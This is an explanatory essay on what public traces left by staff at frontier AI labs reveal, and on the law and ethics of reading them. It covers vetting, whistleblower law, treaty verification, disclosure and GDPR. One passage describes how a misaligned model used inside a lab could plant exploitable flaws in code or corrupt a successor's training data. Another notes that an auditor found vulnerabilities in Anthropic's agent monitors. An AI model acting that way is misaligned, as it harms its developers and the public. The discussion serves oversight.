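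California law is another obstacle. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness from a group that works against economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined roles. Either change would make it harder for applicants to correct mistakes, such as being confused with someone of the same name. The article gives no figures on how many spies such checks catch.

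Vetting also leaves traces. Revelio Labs told The Straits Times that in the last couple of years frontier labs have begun to advertise explicitly for counterintelligence staff, mostly at salaries from $200,000 to about $500,000.

### What a lab may not forbid

Some traces are beyond a lab's control because the law protects the employees who leave them. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay, hours and working conditions with one another, and often when they take a shared complaint to the press. This protection doesn't require union membership, but it excludes supervisors, who may include many research leads. California also forbids employers to ban employees from disclosing their working conditions, but it lets companies protect trade secrets.

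If Larkmere's engineers complain publicly about night shifts that continue until January, the lab probably can't punish them, even though a rival could learn from the complaint how long the training run will last. The lab can still forbid them to say how many chips they are using. The labour board changed its test for overly broad company rules in 2017 and again in 2023, so a lab should have its policy checked against the current test instead of copying an old one. California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which probably protects many posts for or against AI regulation.

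Whistleblower laws protect disclosures about wrongdoing or danger. Any employee in California may report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to a manager with authority to investigate it. In January 2026, SB 53 added protection only for frontier lab employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

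European law is broader in both respects. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities if nobody took appropriate action in time, and people who go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. An employment contract cannot remove these rights.

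Non-disclosure agreements are valid within limits. A lab can sue an engineer who sells its training methods or tells a friend the launch month. But federal law protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, and in California the agreements cannot be used to stop people from talking about harassment or discrimination at work. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, which protects a company's reputation far more than its secrets. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

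### Tighter rules or more openness?

Supporters of tighter rules argue that a spy can do damage without stealing a model's weights. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI, told Fox News Digital that foreign agents "can just find out what they're working on, who their partners are", as Mint reports. Employees can't always tell which details would reveal a secret when combined with others, so a broad rule may be safer than relying on their judgement. The threat from insiders is real, since a jury has convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China, but its extent is much less certain. A former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic says he is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big labs, but NDTV reports no evidence for the figure.

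Broad rules can also suppress the warnings a lab needs to improve its security. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI staff had warned its leaders and board about weak security practices even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In 2023 a researcher wrote an internal memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration and later shared it with some board members. Employees could raise these concerns because they could see how other teams worked. Stricter compartments would have reduced the danger they described, but might also have kept them from noticing it. A lab that introduces compartments therefore needs a few people who can look into all of them and whom any employee can approach without asking a manager.

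American labs have the most to lose in hiring. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at the main AI conferences in 2024, 38% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China is also recruiting such researchers, so an American lab that treats them all as suspects could drive some to the rivals it fears. These figures don't show how many would leave because of a questionnaire, and many would probably accept one if the alternative was losing access to the models they work on.

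The loss to research is harder to measure. Researchers who give talks often learn from the audience's questions. When a fact needs to stay secret only for a time, delaying the talk avoids most of this loss. Larkmere wants to keep its September start secret only until 1 December, so its engineers could give a talk about the run in mid-December.

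## When is it legitimate for outsiders to read these traces?

Labs increasingly use their most capable models for their own coding and research, sometimes before anyone outside has access. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could put exploitable flaws into a lab's software or corrupt its successor's training data. Outsiders would bear some of the harm, so they have good reason to ask when a lab starts using a new model and how well it protects that model. The law helps them only a little, because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for labs to report on internal use, but neither specifies which facts a lab must disclose or make public.

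Staff traces help outsiders check official claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust. A journalist needs no permission to read a job advertisement, and the lab wrote it to attract applicants rather than to reassure a regulator. Suppose Larkmere tells lawmakers that 40 people work on safeguards for its unreleased models, but only 15 public profiles mention such work and nine of those people have recently left. The claim may still be true, because some staff have no profile, but a journalist can now ask Larkmere to explain the difference.

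This argument depends on the traces being reliable, and they are a poor guide to training dates. The public gains little from a date that is probably wrong, so its interest in knowing the date can't justify much intrusion.

### Consent, errors and hostile readers

The main objection is that employees never agreed to have their traces used this way. An engineer who writes "post-training" on his profile so that recruiters can find him does not expect strangers to combine it with his posting hours and a colleague's cancelled talk to work out his employer's schedule. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of *contextual integrity* holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. The objection is much weaker for job advertisements, because companies write them for everyone to see.

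Wrong guesses also harm people who had no part in making them. A newsletter might say that a Larkmere tester has gone quiet because a launch is near, when she is having medical treatment. Readers lose very little by believing this, but she may have to explain her absence to strangers, and Larkmere may suspect her of tipping off the newsletter. A correct guess could get her into the same trouble, since a lab looking for a leaker will probably start with the person in the story.

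Published methods can also help people with worse motives. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that his work could help people evade monitoring, but thinks the benefits outweigh the small added risk. The same defence seems fair for a general explanation of how to read staff traces, since the attackers who emailed OpenAI's employees in 2024 found their targets without one. The defence is much weaker for a list of names or a working search tool, which would save an attacker most of the effort.

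### Personnel evidence in proposed treaties

Governments might one day have a better claim than journalists to watch researchers. If countries agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the others are complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would cap the size of training runs and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. To check the research restrictions, the United States and China could interview people who used to work on the restricted topics, monitor where they now work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The resulting reports would have to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

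Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because few people would need to be checked. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with probably only hundreds critical to frontier development. The estimate itself relies on staff traces. Published credits for six models or model families add up to 2,708 contributors, but Anthropic and xAI give too little detail to count. If it took 15 minutes to check where one person works, checking 5,000 people four times a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs.

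The draft's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But the centre funded the scientists' projects, so they got something in return for letting it know what they were doing. It would be harder to win support for a treaty that only monitored AI researchers.

An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists "tracking of relevant personnel" among the ways intelligence services could look for hidden chips and data centres. It puts the number of relevant experts at hundreds to thousands and argues that a country would find it very difficult to build advanced chip production without them. But the entry says only that "various measures" could confirm that these people are not working on a secret project, without specifying the measures.

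The idea also has few backers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include whistleblower protection, but only two include monitoring researchers' employment, and Scher was the lead author of both.

Scher's 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research, eight of which are for finding or preventing covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets, the search for unknown ones, and interviews with researchers. Employment monitoring no longer has its own entry, though Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring.

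Scher thinks the people who can push the frontier plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to watch. But their work leaves little physical trace. He cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models had taken the capacity of fewer than eight H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) to develop. That is more than most people own, but far too little to find by satellite or from an electricity bill. An employment check could confirm that someone teaches at a university but miss the forbidden research they do in the evenings. Testing whether an idea works at a large scale takes more chips and is easier to detect.

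Reading public traces would mainly catch people who aren't trying to hide, such as a researcher who publishes forbidden results because he thinks the ban is wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would be easy to apply to AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence from social media posts and news reports. It treats the first group as full layers of verification, because large groups struggle to keep secrets. Social media posts and news reports are only one of 15 supplements, all of which are limited in scope or possible to get around. For example, a post might reveal that someone is building a data centre, which inspectors could then visit.

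The harm from a false alarm also depends on what a government does next. Suppose a treaty body follows 20,000 researchers and flags 440 who have suddenly disappeared from professional life. Forty of them have joined a secret project, and the others have retired, fallen ill or changed careers. Interviewing all 440 confidentially may be a reasonable way to find the project, but taking away their right to travel is not. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or excessive surveillance. The register of researchers would also need protection from foreign intelligence services.

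### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that AI research needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of revealing a forbidden project, the chance that at least one did so would be 94%. If AI systems did most of the work and only 20 people were involved, it would be 18%. Need-to-know rules appeal to labs because they leave fewer people who could reveal a secret, but this also makes a forbidden project harder for an inspector to detect.

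Scher expects the balance between human and AI researchers to shift substantially within the next several years. Most AI research now needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once models are good enough at research. Models are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, particularly if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. They also don't leave public traces such as professional profiles, job changes or conference withdrawals.

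Some traces would change meaning if labs became largely automated. At present, a lab that stops hiring researchers may have run into trouble or shelved a project. A largely automated lab that stops hiring may have handed the project to its models and be moving faster than before. A reader who learned to interpret hiring in the 2020s could then mistake a speedup for a slowdown.

Even with automation, Baker and colleagues expect labs to keep human leaders, staff who oversee the models, and workers who build and maintain data centres. Job advertisements for electricians and cooling engineers may therefore stay informative for longer than those for researchers, although they show only that a lab is adding capacity. Scher also sees an advantage in automation, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

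### More direct ways to find out

Outsiders would have less reason to study employees if they could get the answers from labs, auditors or buildings.

| Source | What it can show about timing | What it can show about security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | When a model entered internal use, if the rules ask for the date | Which safeguards the lab says it has, and how it tested them | The lab writes it |
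| Auditors | The recorded start and end of a training run | Whether a control holds when somebody tries to get past it | They need access and may not be free to publish |
| Monitoring of data centres | When a site opens and when its chips draw power | On inspection, whether its physical protection matches the lab's claims | Power use doesn't identify the model |

Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose how their internal models relate to released ones, how long the models work without human steering, and roughly how many employees can use them. The number of users matters for security because any user could misuse the models or lose control of an account. Outsiders could hardly estimate that number from employees' profiles, which don't show who has access to which models.

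Labs can reasonably object that competitors might learn about a new pretraining run from such reports well before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs give auditors and regulators the sensitive details first and the public a version after a short delay. This protects most of the lab's commercial advantage, but the public must trust the regulator in the meantime. That is one reason journalists will probably keep reading job advertisements even if disclosure improves.

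Auditors can test a lab's claims. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An advertisement for a security engineer could not have revealed these flaws, and neither could Anthropic's own description of the systems if the company did not know about them.

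Under the draft treaty, inspectors would also know exactly when each declared training run started, whereas outsiders now struggle to date one to within a few months. Runs above a certain size could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing. The limit is low enough that 16 H100s would reach it in about a week. Inspectors would not know about undeclared runs, so the treaty also needs ways to find hidden chips.

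Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because they need cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings of their size. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. But a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, who leave fewer traces, so staff traces can't make up for what satellites miss.

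Electricity use can show when a data centre's chips are busy. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many calculations it has performed. This would date a burst of activity far better than a change of job title. But the chips might be training a model or answering customers' questions, and Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw are too coarse to fully verify a site's use. An operator can also hide a data centre underground or inside a power station. Still, watching an undisguised site has the great advantage of singling out no employee.

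### The law on public personal data

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to personal data that anyone can read, so publishing something about yourself does not give everyone else the right to collect it.

In December 2024 CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined KASPR €240,000. KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. According to CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR*, the company had collected the details of users who had chosen to limit who could see them. It kept the data for five years after each update, and since updates generally came when somebody changed jobs, the five-year period kept restarting. It did not inform the people concerned until 2022, and then only in English. When they asked where it had got their details, KASPR replied that the sources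 were publicly accessible. CNIL's *Data scraping* explains that this answer was inadequate because KASPR knew some of its sources and had listed them in its privacy policy.

Someone who compiles a spreadsheet of 300 Larkmere employees in Paris could face similar duties. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that CNIL requires people to be informed within thirty days of collection, when they are first contacted, or when their data is passed to somebody else. But KASPR was selling contact details for marketing, so its case does not settle what a reporter or an academic may do. The GDPR requires member states to make exceptions for journalism and academic expression where necessary, and it relaxes the duty to inform people when informing them would take a researcher disproportionate effort.

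Canada's position looks similar to Europe's. Thompson and Hua (2025), in *Data scraping under fire*, warn on a law firm's website that indiscriminate scraping of Canadians' publicly accessible personal information will probably be unlawful. (Scraping means using software to copy large amounts of data from websites.)

American law is more permissive. California's privacy act largely excludes information that people have made public themselves. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the federal law against hacking, but later that year a lower court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The agreement, as quoted by Mondaq, forbids the use of robots, browser plug-ins or "any other technology" to copy profiles. Someone who reads 20 profiles by hand is therefore much safer legally than someone who runs a program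 over 2,000, even if both record the same facts.

Researchers have ethical duties beyond what the law requires. American rules on research with human subjects exempt many studies that use only publicly available information, so a university's review board may never examine them closely. In 2016 researchers in Denmark released data on almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about sex and drugs, and defended the release by saying the data were already public. The users had written those answers for potential partners, and the release made it far easier for an employer or a relative to find them. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by keeping less data. To learn whether testers post less before a launch, for example, they need only weekly totals for the group, so they can delete the names after counting the posts.

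### What to publish, and about whom

Suppose a reporter studying Larkmere's public record finds that 30 of about 100 people who worked on safeguards left within a year. This is important information about Larkmere and doesn't expose anyone in particular, so she can publish it after asking Larkmere for its own figures. But an aggregate protects people only when the group is large enough. If the team had only four members and three had left, anyone with access to a careers site could identify them from the same kind of statistic.

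She has also learned that one of the 30 left during a divorce. Readers don't need to know this to judge Larkmere, even though it would make the story more vivid and might explain one of the departures. If he had left because managers ignored his warnings, that would be relevant because it concerns the organisation. But reporting it would put him at risk, so she should talk to him before deciding whether to use it.

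One engineer's posts suggest that he is at the new data centre this week for the start of a training run. Publishing this immediately would tell a violent reader where to find him and tell a rival what Larkmere is doing. If she waits a month and leaves out his name, she removes the danger to him and makes the information less useful to the rival. Most stories about oversight can wait that long, because a lab's use of a powerful model without telling the regulator matters just as much a month later. If she had evidence that Larkmere was doing something dangerous now, waiting would be harder to defend, and she should take the evidence to the authorities straight away.

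Larkmere's chief executive can expect more scrutiny than the engineer. If she tells investors that security comes first, the reporter may compare that claim with the company's hiring, its spending and her own earlier statements. Her address and her children's school are still not matters of public interest, and a live record of her movements would be dangerous whatever she had told investors. Some people fall in between, such as a research lead with 200,000 followers who likes to hint at launches. The reporter can quote his hints, since he wrote them for an audience, but has no good reason to study his holiday photographs for signs of a release date.

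She should also contact the people who could be harmed before she publishes. When Bellingcat asked the authorities about the flashcards on nuclear weapons, the cards disappeared from public view. Larkmere could likewise use a few days' notice to make a public calendar private or to warn the engineer.
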